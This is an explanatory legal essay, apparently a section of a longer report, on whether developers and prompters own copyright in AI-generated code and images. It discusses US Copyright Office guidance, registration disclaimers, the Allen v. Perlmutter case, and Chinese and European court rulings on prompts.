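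The passage on assistive uses is the most helpful to programmers. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that using AI to enhance human expression does not limit copyright, and said that whether a use is assistive depends on how someone uses a system, not on what kind of system it is. A developer loses no copyright protection by asking an AI system to find a bug and then writing the fix, or by asking for an outline and then writing the code without copying from the output.

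Refactoring may or may not involve expressive choices by the tool. A tool that renames a variable throughout a file makes none, but an AI system asked to "clean up this module" may divide it into new functions, name them and rewrite half the text. The Office said that uses in which the system makes expressive choices need further analysis, so calling the task "refactoring" does not settle who the author is.

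### A patch of 200 lines

Suppose a developer contributes to an open-source backup program in her own time. She has written 50 lines of code that set the upload order based on each file's size, age and frequency of change. She gives these lines to an AI system and asks it to add code that resumes interrupted uploads. The system returns 200 lines, which include her 50 unchanged. She dislikes its rules for retrying a failed upload, which take up 30 lines, so she replaces those lines with 30 that she writes herself.

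| Part of the patch | Lines | Probable position under the report | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output she left unchanged | 120 | No copyright | She had dictated the text, or her design contained protectable structure that the output follows |
| Her own code, still in the output | 50 | She has copyright | The code had no original expression to begin with |
| Code she rewrote by hand | 30 | She has copyright in what she wrote | Efficiency or compatibility left her no real choice |

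Anyone could copy the 120 lines without infringing her copyright, but copying the whole patch would probably infringe it because the patch includes the other 80 lines.

However, copyright may protect less than 40 percent of the patch. Her 50 lines may include imports and standard error handling, which the *Altai* filter would remove. The 30 rewritten lines may contain an unusual retry policy, but copyright covers only her way of writing it, so another project can implement the same policy in different code. If she had only changed one variable name on each of 30 lines, git would show 30 changed lines that might contain no authorship. Ten lines written with many free choices about structure can contain more authorship than a hundred that follow a required format.

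She also has a weak claim to the arrangement of the patch. The system placed her code and fitted the rest around it, and she accepted the result. Her claim would be stronger if she had generated many separate functions, kept some of them and designed their order and connections herself. Three blocks of code are close to the number the Office usually considers too few, although it could treat an arrangement of many smaller parts inside those blocks differently.

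The finished patch doesn't show any of this history. If she commits everything at once, git will attribute all 200 lines to her. She could instead commit her 50 lines first, then the generated output, then her rewrite. Separate commits would give her much better evidence in a dispute, though they would not change who owns what.

### Registering code that AI helped to write

If she wants to register the patch, she will have to separate these parts, at least roughly. The guidance quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Developments at the U.S. Copyright Office in 2024* (2024) gives applicants "a duty to disclose the inclusion of AI-generated content" if there is more than a minimal amount, and to explain briefly what the human author contributed. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) puts the threshold at an "appreciable amount".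 Neither phrase gives a number of lines. One generated line in a module of a thousand would almost certainly fall below the threshold, while 120 in a patch of 200 would be hard to call minimal.

The applicant uses the Office's Standard Application, describes what the human author created, and disclaims the generated material by listing it under "Materials Excluded". According to Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe's summary of the instructions, the application should not name the AI tool. The applicant does not have to mark individual lines. Excluding "source code generated by artificial intelligence" is enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky*, which calls the procedure "deceptively easy".

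The Office may cancel a registration that omits the disclaimer, and the duty to include it also covers existing registrations, as Chauvet and Mottahed note. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official* (2023) explains that applicants with a pending application can report the missing information to the Office, while those who already have a certificate should file a supplementary registration.

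An inaccurate certificate can also fail to support a lawsuit. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, this happens only if the applicant knew that the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. An honest mistake is therefore less risky than a deliberate omission. If a developer claimed all 200 lines while knowing that a machine wrote 120 of them, a defendant would have obvious grounds to challenge the certificate.

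An owner who truthfully disclaims AI-generated source code must still show in an infringement suit that the defendant copied the human contribution, and a general exclusion of AI-generated code doesn't identify that contribution. Bloomberg Government warns that it is unclear how owners can best prove such copying when the code comes from an agentic workflow, in which an AI system itself carries out a series of steps.

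The Office does register programs that contain AI-generated code. In February 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Copyright Office allows registration of computer programs w/ AI-generated source code* (2025) reported that a search of the Office's records had found registrations of computer programs that excluded the AI-generated source code. These registrations support the developer's claim to her own 80 lines but not to the other 120, because the applicants did not claim the AI-generated code.

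The figures for all types of work need the same caution. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports that the number of registered works that include AI-generated material grew from "hundreds" in the Office's January 2025 report to more than 6,000 by April 2026. The next month, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Perlmutter, the head of the Office, had told senators of more than 7,000 claims in which applicants disclaimed the AI-generated parts. For comparison, the Office registers several hundred thousand claims of all kinds each year. The AI figures show that using AI does not disqualify a work, but they do not count people whom the Office recognised as authors because of their prompts.

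### Coding agents after January 2025

The Office limited its conclusion to the technology of the time, saying that more user control might call for a different conclusion and that more automation might strengthen this one. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), it promised to supplement its 2023 guidance and update its manual of registration practice. The Office was still defending its view of prompts in January 2026, in litigation with Jason Allen.

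Coding agents have changed in both directions that the U.S. Copyright Office anticipated. A current agent can read a repository, plan a change, edit several files, run the tests and fix whatever fails. It is less likely than the 2025 image generator to ignore an explicit instruction. But a developer can now delegate a much larger task with one short prompt, leaving the agent to choose the data structures, the division into functions and most of the names. Agents also write plans and intermediate instructions for themselves, which resembles the internal rewriting of prompts that the Office said makes the user's lack of control "even clearer". For tasks delegated this way, the Office's argument is probably stronger in 2026 than when the Office made it.

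Writing a longer specification may not help much, because developers mostly specify behaviour: what the program accepts, what it returns, how fast it runs and what happens when something fails. Thorough tests can constrain all of this, but while the developer may have copyright in the tests, it doesn't cover the behaviour they require. If the requirements leave only one efficient implementation, merger rules out copyright in that code, even if a person typed every character. To become an author through a specification, the developer would have to make choices in it that could reasonably have gone another way, such as how to divide the program and organise its parts, and a prompt that does this in enough detail starts to resemble a draft of the program.

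The Office's conclusion is least secure for developers who work closely with an agent. Such a developer may spend several hours reading each edit, rejecting parts of it, specifying replacements and reorganising functions. Some instructions will only describe behaviour, some will dictate text that the agent copies, and others will fall in between. Under the report, the dictated text has a good claim to protection and the rest needs a case-by-case decision. A court would need the record of the session to decide, because dictated and generated lines look the same in the finished patch.

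## Allen v. Perlmutter: the argument that the prompter is the author

Jason Allen, a Colorado artist suing the Copyright Office, argues that a person who directs an AI system with prompts is the author of what it produces. Thaler raised the same argument too late. Allen made his picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with Midjourney, and it won the fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The case was still pending in the federal district court in Colorado on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement* (2026).

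### How Allen made the picture

Allen applied for registration in September 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The Office knew from press coverage of the prize that he had used Midjourney, so the examiner asked for his prompts. He refused, later telling the Office that disclosure could be like "explaining a magic trick". He did say that they covered the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and era, and how lifelike the picture should look.

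Allen said he had entered prompts "at least 624 times". Midjourney returned four images for each prompt, and its "variations" feature produced four more in the style and composition of any image he selected. He eventually accepted one image and edited it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023) lists what he removed: a crack in the floor, a deformed tower, a dark scar in the cityscape and a blemish in the sky. He then enlarged the picture with Gigapixel, another AI program.

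The U.S. Copyright Office refused the application three times, the last in September 2023, because Allen would not disclaim the Midjourney image. It was less consistent about his Photoshop edits. In June 2023 it accepted that they contained enough original authorship to register. Three months later its Review Board left the question open, noting that he had filled some gaps with a Photoshop tool that needs little or no user input. By January 2026 the Office was telling the court that Allen "likely could have successfully registered the Work" if he had disclaimed the rest.

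That registration would have been of little use to Allen, because it would have covered only the retouching, and the people he complains about copied the whole picture. One of them, an Australian named Adrian Elton, used the picture in his own artwork and wrote that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred".

Allen sued on 26 September 2024. In April 2025, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported that he had hired Thaler's lawyer. On 25 August 2025 he moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The government opposed his motion and filed its own on 16 January 2026. Allen replied on 27 February, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which publishes the filings. In *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026.

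### The camera and the film director

Allen relies most on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 Supreme Court decision on photography that Thaler had dismissed as a product of the Gilded Age. Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882, and a lithographic company copied the portrait. According to The Illusion of More's *Internet Archive as Cautionary Tale*, the company's main defence was that the machine, not Sarony, had made the image.

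The Court disagreed. It defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin", and held that Sarony met the definition because he had worked from his own mental conception and given it visible form by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, arranging the light and shade, and evoking the expression he wanted. The Court also thought Congress had probably left photographs out of an 1802 statute only because they did not yet exist. Allen (2024) makes the same argument about AI tools in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection*, he adds that "the camera captures and develops the photograph", yet everyone accepts the photographer as its author.

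Later courts required even less from photographers. In 1921 Judge Learned Hand wrote that no photograph could be "unaffected by the personal influence of the author", a line quoted in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Allen also cites a 1962 decision that a "faint trace of originality" is enough.

The low creativity threshold helps Allen less than he suggests. The government argued that most of the picture's creativity was not his, and never said that the picture lacked creativity. But a low threshold could still make him the author of any part that reflects his prompts, even a small one, and he argues that "at least some" of the work reflects his decisions. The government can answer that he should then have claimed that part and disclaimed the rest.

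Allen's better argument is about repetition. He compares himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps getting the shot wrong, and notes that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue is 148. After each output, he worked out which words Midjourney had followed and which it had ignored, then reworded the prompt. He estimates that generating and reviewing the images took 114 hours. He says that with different training data he would have kept going until he got the image in his head. On this account, the picture originated with him because he kept the same target however the tool behaved and rejected whatever missed it.

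The strength of this argument depends on how detailed Allen's intended image was. He describes it as women with orbs for heads, dressed in the Victorian style, in a science-fiction opera house with a portal. Thousands of quite different pictures would match that description. Allen also says that after 624 prompts he was "somewhat satisfied" with a set of four images, and that he finished three pictures before choosing the one he liked best, which suggests that he did not have one exact picture in mind.

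Two of his textual arguments are weaker. He quotes section 102 of the Copyright Act as protecting works made "directly or with the aid of a machine or device", but in the full sentence those words describe how people perceive or reproduce a work, such as by using a projector to watch a film. He also relies on a sentence in the Office's 1965 report about whether the elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Allen argues that the Office may therefore refuse a work only if the machine did both, and that he did the conceiving. The government reads the sentence to mean that an author must both conceive and execute the expression. The sentence contrasts a work that is basically human with one that is wholly the machine's, and does not cover a work that a person conceives and a machine executes.

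Edward Lee, the law professor who had criticised the Office's 2025 report, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025. His law review article *Prompting Progress* argues that the Office requires authors to have sufficient control, avoid random elements, predict the final work and dictate its specific results, and that none of these requirements has any basis in the Constitution, Supreme Court precedent or the Copyright Act. The word "control" does not appear in section 102 or in *Sarony*'s definition of an author. But a court that asks to whom a picture "owes its origin" needs some way to choose between the prompter and the system, and one obvious way is to ask who decided what the picture looks like. Lee is right that authorship doesn't require predicting the final work, though the Office's 2025 report also says this.

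### The government's answers

The government accepts that an author can use a machine and need not make the work by hand, but it disputes what *Sarony* shows. Sarony posed Wilde and arranged the light, while Allen's prompts, as he described them to the Office, named a tone, a style and an era. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) notes that Sarony also employed human assistants, which might suggest that he could delegate the arranging and remain the author. The government replies that the Supreme Court never considered what any assistants did. The Court had before it a finding that Sarony made the arrangement "entirely" himself.

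A photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), an appeals court considered a photograph of a girl riding on her father's shoulders outside a church. The photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried, or the church against a bright blue sky. So even if a court fully accepted the comparison with a camera, Allen might have rights in only some features of his picture.

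The U.S. Copyright Office argues that the effort Allen describes counts against him, because a person who needs 624 attempts is not determining the result. It cites *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), in which the appeals court whose decisions bind the Colorado judge wrote that "we look only at the final product, not the process". The quotation is awkward for the government because its case against Allen depends on the process, since nobody could tell from the finished picture that Midjourney made it. The two positions are compatible only if *Meshwerks* is about whether a work is creative enough, while the work's history determines who created it.

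The government also used Midjourney's documentation, in which the company told users that:

- prompts work best as "simple, short sentences", and very long ones are not always better;
- the system does not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do;
- a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake;
- the system will randomise anything the user leaves out.

One prompt in the documentation, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Allen's prompts were presumably much longer, but keeping them secret probably hurt his case more than anything in the documentation, because the Office could not compare the last prompt with the picture. He had also never told the Office that he specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights.

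In a footnote to its brief, the government argues that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. It also argues that at each stage he could only accept the entire image or reject it and try again. That seems too strong, because the same brief describes the variations feature, which carried an image's style and composition into the next four images. However, Midjourney had originally produced that composition.

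Allen also argues that artists may adopt lucky accidents as their own, like the engraver startled by thunder. The government answers that the engraver still made the mark, and that the decision does not let anyone adopt a mark made by somebody else. Allen had conceded something similar in his motion, writing that selecting a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

### What a ruling could decide

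Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review federal agencies' decisions. Judge William Martinez will ask whether the Office's refusal was "arbitrary, capricious" or contrary to law, rather than decide from scratch whether Allen is an author. He will normally consider only the evidence that the Office had.

Allen and the government disagree about how much the court should defer to the Copyright Office. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. Allen therefore wants the court to decide his case without deferring to the Office. The government replies that the meaning of "author" is settled, and that the Office merely applied it to the facts. A court upholds an agency's factual findings if a reasonable mind could accept the evidence for them, even if the judge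 would have reached a different conclusion.

If Martinez agrees with the government on this, he could uphold the refusal by finding that the Office reasonably thought an early version of Midjourney, working from prompts the Office never saw, had determined most of the picture. Software developers would learn very little from such a ruling. A holding that prompts can only convey ideas would matter far more, but Martinez does not need it to decide the case. The government has excluded newer models, released in early 2025, that can edit an image step by step in response to plain English.

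A victory for Allen could also be narrow. The government says the court can order the Office only to reconsider the application, not to register the picture.

Another way to get a court to decide is to sue an infringer, which an applicant may do even after the Office has refused registration. Allen cites a 2002 decision about jewellery designs which held that a jury in such a case does not have to accept the Office's view. A developer who sued could put the prompts, the intermediate versions and the final code in evidence, and the court would have to decide directly who wrote what.

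### Is a prompt like source code?

Allen's complaint also compares Midjourney to a calculator, since nobody credits a theorem to the calculator that did the arithmetic. For programmers, the closer comparison is a compiler, which translates source code into object code, the instructions a machine can run. The compiler produces every byte of the object code and determines many details that the programmer didn't specify, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, but copyright law still protects the object code as the programmer's work. If a prompt were just source code in a more convenient language, its writer would have the same claim to the output.

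Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a function that removes duplicate e-mail addresses from a list, ignores capital letters and keeps the first copy of each address. Either of these would do:

```python
def unique_emails(addresses):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for address in addresses:
        key = address.lower()
        if key not in seen:
            seen.add(key)
            result.append(address)
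    return result
```

```python
def unique_emails(addresses):
    first = {}
    for address in addresses:
        first.setdefault(address.lower(), address)
    return list(first.values())
```

The first function keeps track of the addresses it has already processed and checks each new one against them. The second stores each address under its lower-case form in a dictionary, ignoring later duplicates. The prompt describes both equally well. When Python's compiler translates the first function, it keeps that function's method rather than switching to the second's. The bytecode still creates a set, then a list, and then goes through the addresses in the same order.

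Other compilers discard variable names and rearrange much more. But any of the programmer's choices that remain in the object code were already in the source code. In this respect a compiler is like the printer in *Andrien*. The e-mail prompt, however, doesn't choose between a set and a dictionary, so a tool has no such choice to transcribe.

The relevant difference between a compiler and an AI code generator is whether the developer's expression was in the input and is still in the output. Predictability does not distinguish them, since two compilers can produce different object code from the same source.

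Some programming languages fall in between. In SQL, a language for querying databases, the programmer states which records to find and the database system works out how to find them. The programmer may have copyright in a long query but would struggle to claim the search plan that the system generated. Most prompts for code resemble the query. With pseudocode, at the other end, the developer writes out every step in English, down to the record of addresses already seen, and asks for the same steps in Python. The AI system is then doing something very like a compiler's job, and it makes little difference that the input was in English.

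### Specifications, tests and fifty corrections

We can check what a developer's instructions determined by imagining a second program that also satisfies them. The developer left the system to choose anything that could differ between the two programs. If part of the code could not differ because no other code would work, the merger rule means that no one can own it. The developer can therefore claim at most the choices that were determined by the instructions and not by the program's function.

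| What the developer supplies | What it settles | Does it fix expression? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, for a compiler | The whole text | Yes |
| Step-by-step pseudocode | The steps and their order | Yes, if the steps are more than a standard method |
| A specification of behaviour | Inputs, outputs and limits | No |
| A specification of the design | Modules, data structures and interfaces | Sometimes |
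| A test suite | Results, and the names that the tests call | Rarely |
| "This test still fails" | One more result | No |
| Replacement text for the agent to copy | That text | Yes |

A behavioural specification can run to a hundred pages and still determine only what the software does. In *Payday*, the client's representative had even specified how the software should sort data, but the court noted that she wrote none of the code and did not understand any computer language. A developer who knows the language is better able to dictate code, but describing behaviour more expertly does not bring them closer to authorship.

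Design specifications are a harder case. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and later approved the drawings. An appeals court held that he had contributed only ideas. A diagram with four boxes labelled "import", "clean", "store" and "report" is like that sketch. The Copyright Office treated Kashtanova's drawing more favourably because its lines remained visible in the finished image. A design document could be treated the same way if it divided a large program in an unusual way and that division was still visible in the generated code. The instruction to use a dictionary in the e-mail function would not be enough, because choosing a data structure in a function that small is choosing a method.

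Tests do even less for the developer's claim. Both e-mail functions pass this one:

```python
assert unique_emails(["Ana@x.org", "ana@x.org"]) == ["Ana@x.org"]
```

The tests would also accept many other versions of the program. A speed test would exclude a version that compares every address with every other address, but only because it is inefficient. The exception is a test that contains the exact text the program must print. If that text is a help page, the developer who wrote the page has fixed its expression, and the agent has only copied it into the program.

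A developer who corrects a coding agent fifty times is in a different position from Allen, whose 624 prompts each gave him a new image to accept or reject whole. A coding agent usually keeps the existing files and changes part of them, so a decision from the fifth round can still be visible after the fiftieth. The facts the government relies on therefore don't cover this developer, and the content of the corrections matters more than their number.

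Suppose that thirty-five of the fifty prompts report failing tests or slow performance, ten reorganise the code and five dictate text for the agent to copy. The thirty-five concern only how the program functions, which copyright does not protect, however many hours they took. The five dictated passages belong to the developer if they contain any original expression. Allen's kind of argument best fits the ten that reorganise the code. Each may be too slight to protect alone, as one fold of Oscar Wilde's costume would have been, but the Court in *Sarony* treated a photographer's many small decisions about one picture as authorship when taken together. A court could treat ten decisions about the organisation of one program the same way, provided that efficiency did not dictate them and the agent carried them out as instructed. No American court has yet applied *Sarony* to generated code in this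 way.

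## Courts in China and Europe that have judged prompts

In November 2023, two months after the US Copyright Office refused Jason Allen's application for the third time, a court in Beijing accepted much the same argument from another user of an image generator. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) traces the common belief that nobody can own AI output largely to American disputes, including Allen's and Thaler's. Chinese courts have been more generous to people who write prompts, though they have asked for more proof since 2025. Courts in Prague and Munich have refused protection, but the Munich court used a test that a prompter could in principle meet.

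### Li v. Liu

On 24 February 2023, a person identified in the judgment only as Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu, tagged as an AI illustration. On 2 March, a blogger named Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that identified Li's account. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

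Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), decided on 27 November, records in detail what Li had done:

- Li downloaded two models that other users had published, one for realistic portraits and a smaller add-on for Chinese dress.
- The prompt named the type of picture, described the subject's face, eyes and reddish-brown braids, and asked for evening light, film grain and a particular lens.
- A negative prompt listed what to leave out. Li wrote one group of terms, including "cartoon" and "painting", and copied the much longer remainder from an online forum.
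- The settings included 33 processing steps, a height of 768, a guidance value of 9 (roughly, how closely the system follows the prompt) and the seed 2692150200.

These produced a first image. Li then set the add-on's weight to 0.75, lowered the seed by one, and added a few more words, such as "masterpiece". Each change produced a new image, and Liu copied the fourth image.

The judges acknowledged that the model had "drawn" the lines and colours and that Li had not told it exactly how. They still found that Li had designed the figure through the prompts, set the layout through the parameters, and shown "aesthetic choice and personal judgment" in revising the result. They wrote that courts must decide such claims case by case. A user's claim is stronger if the request differs from other people's and specifically describes the picture's elements and composition.

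The court named Li as the author largely by elimination. Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors, so the model could not be one. Its developers had made a tool but took no part in making this picture, and they claimed no rights in the output under their licence. That left Li, who had set up the model and chosen the final image. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

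The judges also rejected a comparison that the US Copyright Office relies on, between a prompter and a client who commissions a painting. They reasoned that a hired artist has a will of their own, while an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person. This explains why Li had no rival for the copyright, but it doesn't establish that anyone, including Li, decided what the picture looked like.

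During the trial, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures, which the judges took as a sign that the image was not a "mechanical" result that anyone would reach. But changing the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199 also gives a different picture, and that change reflects no artistic preference. The descriptive prompt is better evidence, although many portraits would match it. Li made only three revisions, whereas Allen entered at least 624 prompts, but the court could read Li's prompts.

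The court added that protecting such images would encourage people to create with the newest tools. 万 and 李 (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, reply that copyright law only has to let the AI industry operate normally and need not give it extra incentives. They also argue that elaborate instructions do not by themselves establish originality, because the machine's part weakens the causal link between a person's actions and the output.

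### Chinese courts that asked for records

A second Chinese court, the Changshu People's Court, agreed with the judges in Li's case. It announced on 7 March 2025 that a picture Lin had generated with Midjourney and edited in Photoshop was eligible for copyright, according to National Law Review's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (2025). The picture showed half a heart on a city waterfront, and a property company had used it in a WeChat post and built a three-dimensional installation from it. The court looked for the "original intellectual input of a human", as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025).

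Less than two weeks later, on 19 March, the People's Court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused protection for three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. The claimant, Feng, had asked Midjourney for a children's chair with a "jelly texture" in the shape of a cute pink butterfly. She posted the pictures together with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. After licensing talks failed, the defendants used her prompts to generate similar designs, revised them over several rounds and sold the chairs. She claimed 200,000 yuan.

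The judge asked Feng to recreate the pictures. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that the same prompts gave a completely different result. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the court required clear records of the creative process, showing that the user had made distinctive choices and changed the first output by refining prompts or adjusting settings. Feng had no such evidence, and an appeals court in Suzhou upheld the decision.

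According to Technology's Legal Edge, all three courts applied the same principle to different facts. Li and Lin revised their pictures, while Feng claimed output generated in a single pass. This reading fits the results. By that standard, the defendants who reworked Feng's design may have had a better claim to their version than she had to hers.

The Beijing Internet Court later rejected a claim for lack of records. The plaintiff, Zhou, said he had made an image called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" and accused a former business partner of using it without permission. He had not kept the original prompts or generation records. During the lawsuit he offered a simulation instead, but it only described the finished picture, using the AI software's image-to-text function. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort* reports that the court found this insufficient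 and that an appeals court agreed.

Li had also relied on a video reconstructing the steps. It was convincing because Stable Diffusion could repeat the process when given the same model, settings and seed. Feng's prompts did not reproduce her pictures, and Zhou could not show that he had written the prompts he offered. A successful reconstruction proves which inputs someone used, but the court must still decide whether those inputs contained enough creative choice.

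The Beijing court has not abandoned its earlier ruling. It put Li's case first in a collection of model AI cases (北京互联网法院, *涉人工智能典型案例*, 2025) dated six days before it announced Zhou's defeat. But it required Zhou to prove his creative process, whereas it had assumed that Li created the picture independently because nobody had shown otherwise.

张 (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, would make such records a formal condition of protection. He objects to Chinese courts treating image generators like cameras, because a camera mechanically fixes the photographer's conception while a generator transforms it on its own. Authors would also have to show that they could already visualise their conception and had enough control to make it an effective cause of the final expression. The records would also mark the limits of the right.

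Courts have been less willing to protect prompts than pictures. According to China Law Insight, the Zhangjiagang court held that Feng's prompts were not copyrightable either. National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports that a Shanghai court reached the same conclusion about six sets of prompts for fantasy illustrations of jellyfish, mushrooms and koi in the style of Alphonse Mucha. *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026) dates the decision to 6 November 2025. These rulings are a weak guide to whether copyright protects a detailed software design, which contains much more text and structure than a list of subjects and styles.

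On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how judges should handle AI disputes, but it chose not to settle whether AI output can be copyrighted. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that views on the question had differed too widely, 孟 (2026) reports in *最高法发布重要《意见》*. According to 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court intends to return to such questions when judges have more experience, and China's current five-year plan calls for rules on who owns AI output.

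*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises an official commentary in which the drafters also said that no country had yet regulated the question. This overlooks the British statute of 1988. The drafters were more willing to decide about patents, where a person who uses AI counts as the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features.

孟 reports that, under the opinions, users infringe if they knew or should have known of an earlier work, generated something substantially similar to it, and have no defence such as fair use. So a contributor in China may be liable for generated code without being its author.

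### The European test

The European Union's main test of originality started with software. A 1991 directive, which Directive 2009/24 replaced, protected a program if it was "the author's own intellectual creation" and ruled out any other test, such as quality or artistic merit. The EU's Court of Justice later extended this test to other kinds of work. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Πνευματικά δικαιώματα σε κώδικα παραγόμενο από LLM* (2026), a Greek version of the FSFE's article, explains that the work must reflect its author's personality, which means the author could make free and creative choices.

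The directive protects the expression of a program in any form, but not the ideas and principles behind the program or its interfaces. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), a company had written a program with the same functions as a competitor's statistical software, without having seen the source code. The Court of Justice held that the directive does not protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. In *BSA* (2010), a case about graphical interfaces, the court had also held that expression dictated by its technical function is not original, which is much like the merger doctrine in American law.

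Under the directive, the author of a program is the person or people who created it, or an organisation where national law allows this. No EU legislation deals specifically with copyright in AI output. In 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, asked member states whether this was a problem. Most thought existing EU and national principles were adequate, according to FSFE. They agreed that copyright does not cover a work generated wholly by AI, but may cover a partly generated one if the human contribution to the creative process was significant. These answers do not bind courts, and they do not define "significant".

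### Prague and Munich

In 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague considered a picture made with the image generator DALL-E. The claimant had asked for two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, with only their hands showing, and a law firm had used the result on its website. He lost because he had only his own testimony to prove that the picture came from his prompt, and because Czech law, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's summary of the ruling, requires a work to be the unique result of a natural person's creative activity. The court thought the prompt might be the theme or idea of a work, which copyright does not protect.

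The Munich Local Court (AG München) gave a much fuller analysis in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), decided on 13 February 2026. The claimant had used AI to generate three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two men had already argued about whether copyright can protect AI output. The judge suspected that they were litigating partly out of academic interest, but could not show that this was their only purpose, so he decided the case.

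| Logo | What the claimant supplied | Why the court refused protection |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a law book floating in front of it | Two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website of legal texts | No creative decision that could have influenced the output |
| Envelope in front of a building with columns | A carefully tested prompt of 1,700 characters | Mostly general descriptions, with the choice of shapes and some of the colours left to the AI |
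| Handshake and bell | A short prompt, a choice among four images, and a series of corrections | The corrections fixed mistakes, had little influence on the design, or left the result open |

The 1,700-character prompt asked for a "modern, minimal, and distinctly original" design and suggested navy blue plus other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The judge compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer. The time the claimant had spent and his argument that he had paid for a premium version of the tool were irrelevant.

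For the third logo, the claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone after each cut. But many of his instructions were like "make the bell look more artistic", which left the meaning of "artistic" up to the system. Others specified which hand should have darker skin and which should have a suit sleeve. The court held that even these instructions made only slight adjustments to features that the AI had already shaped.

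The judgment allows for copyright protection through prompting. A person can influence the output creatively while prompting or by editing it afterwards. The creative elements in the prompts must "dominate" the output so much that the object as a whole is the person's own original creation. Choosing one of several outputs is not enough.

Li would probably have failed the demanding dominance requirement. Li specified the light, the lens and the subject's hair, which is more than most of the Munich instructions did, but the Beijing judges accepted that the model had drawn practically every line. Li's prompt also included the word "masterpiece", which leaves as much to the system as "more artistic" does.

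The judgment is useful because the claimant had submitted his prompts and the judge assessed them for each logo. The claimant had to prove a creative contribution, and he lost because the content of his prompts did not show one. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* calls the judgment a "foundational blueprint", which is generous because the local court's reasoning does not bind other German judges and the court gave no example of a prompt that would pass.

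### From pictures to programs

All of these rulings are about pictures. No Chinese court appears to have decided who is the author of AI-generated code. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's article is about code, but the national European ruling it cites is the Prague picture case. The lack of rulings on code matters more as the share of generated code grows. Guadamuz cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code.

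The need for a human author carries over easily to code, because neither Chinese nor EU law exempts programs. The EU's formula for originality also carries over, since it was first used for software. The main difference is that less of a typical coding prompt can count toward authorship. The vague instructions in the Munich case failed because they left the choice to the system, but even a precise instruction to a coding tool fails if it only describes what the program should do. The same is true under American law.

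An instruction about how to organise the program is more likely to support a claim of authorship, unless efficiency or compatibility required that organisation. Under the Munich test, though, the developer would have to show that such choices dominated the result.

*Li v. Liu* is harder to apply to code than to images. The Beijing judges gave credit for requests that differ from other people's, but programmers often want the conventional solution because others will have to maintain it. The judges also excluded results that anyone following the same formula would reach, and that exclusion would cover a leap-year test. Li's "aesthetic choice" has some counterpart in how a programmer organises a large system, but very little in a bug report.

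Images are also easier to investigate than code. *China's Software Copyright Registration* (2026) points out that AI-generated images often have a recognisable style, while generated code looks like any other code.

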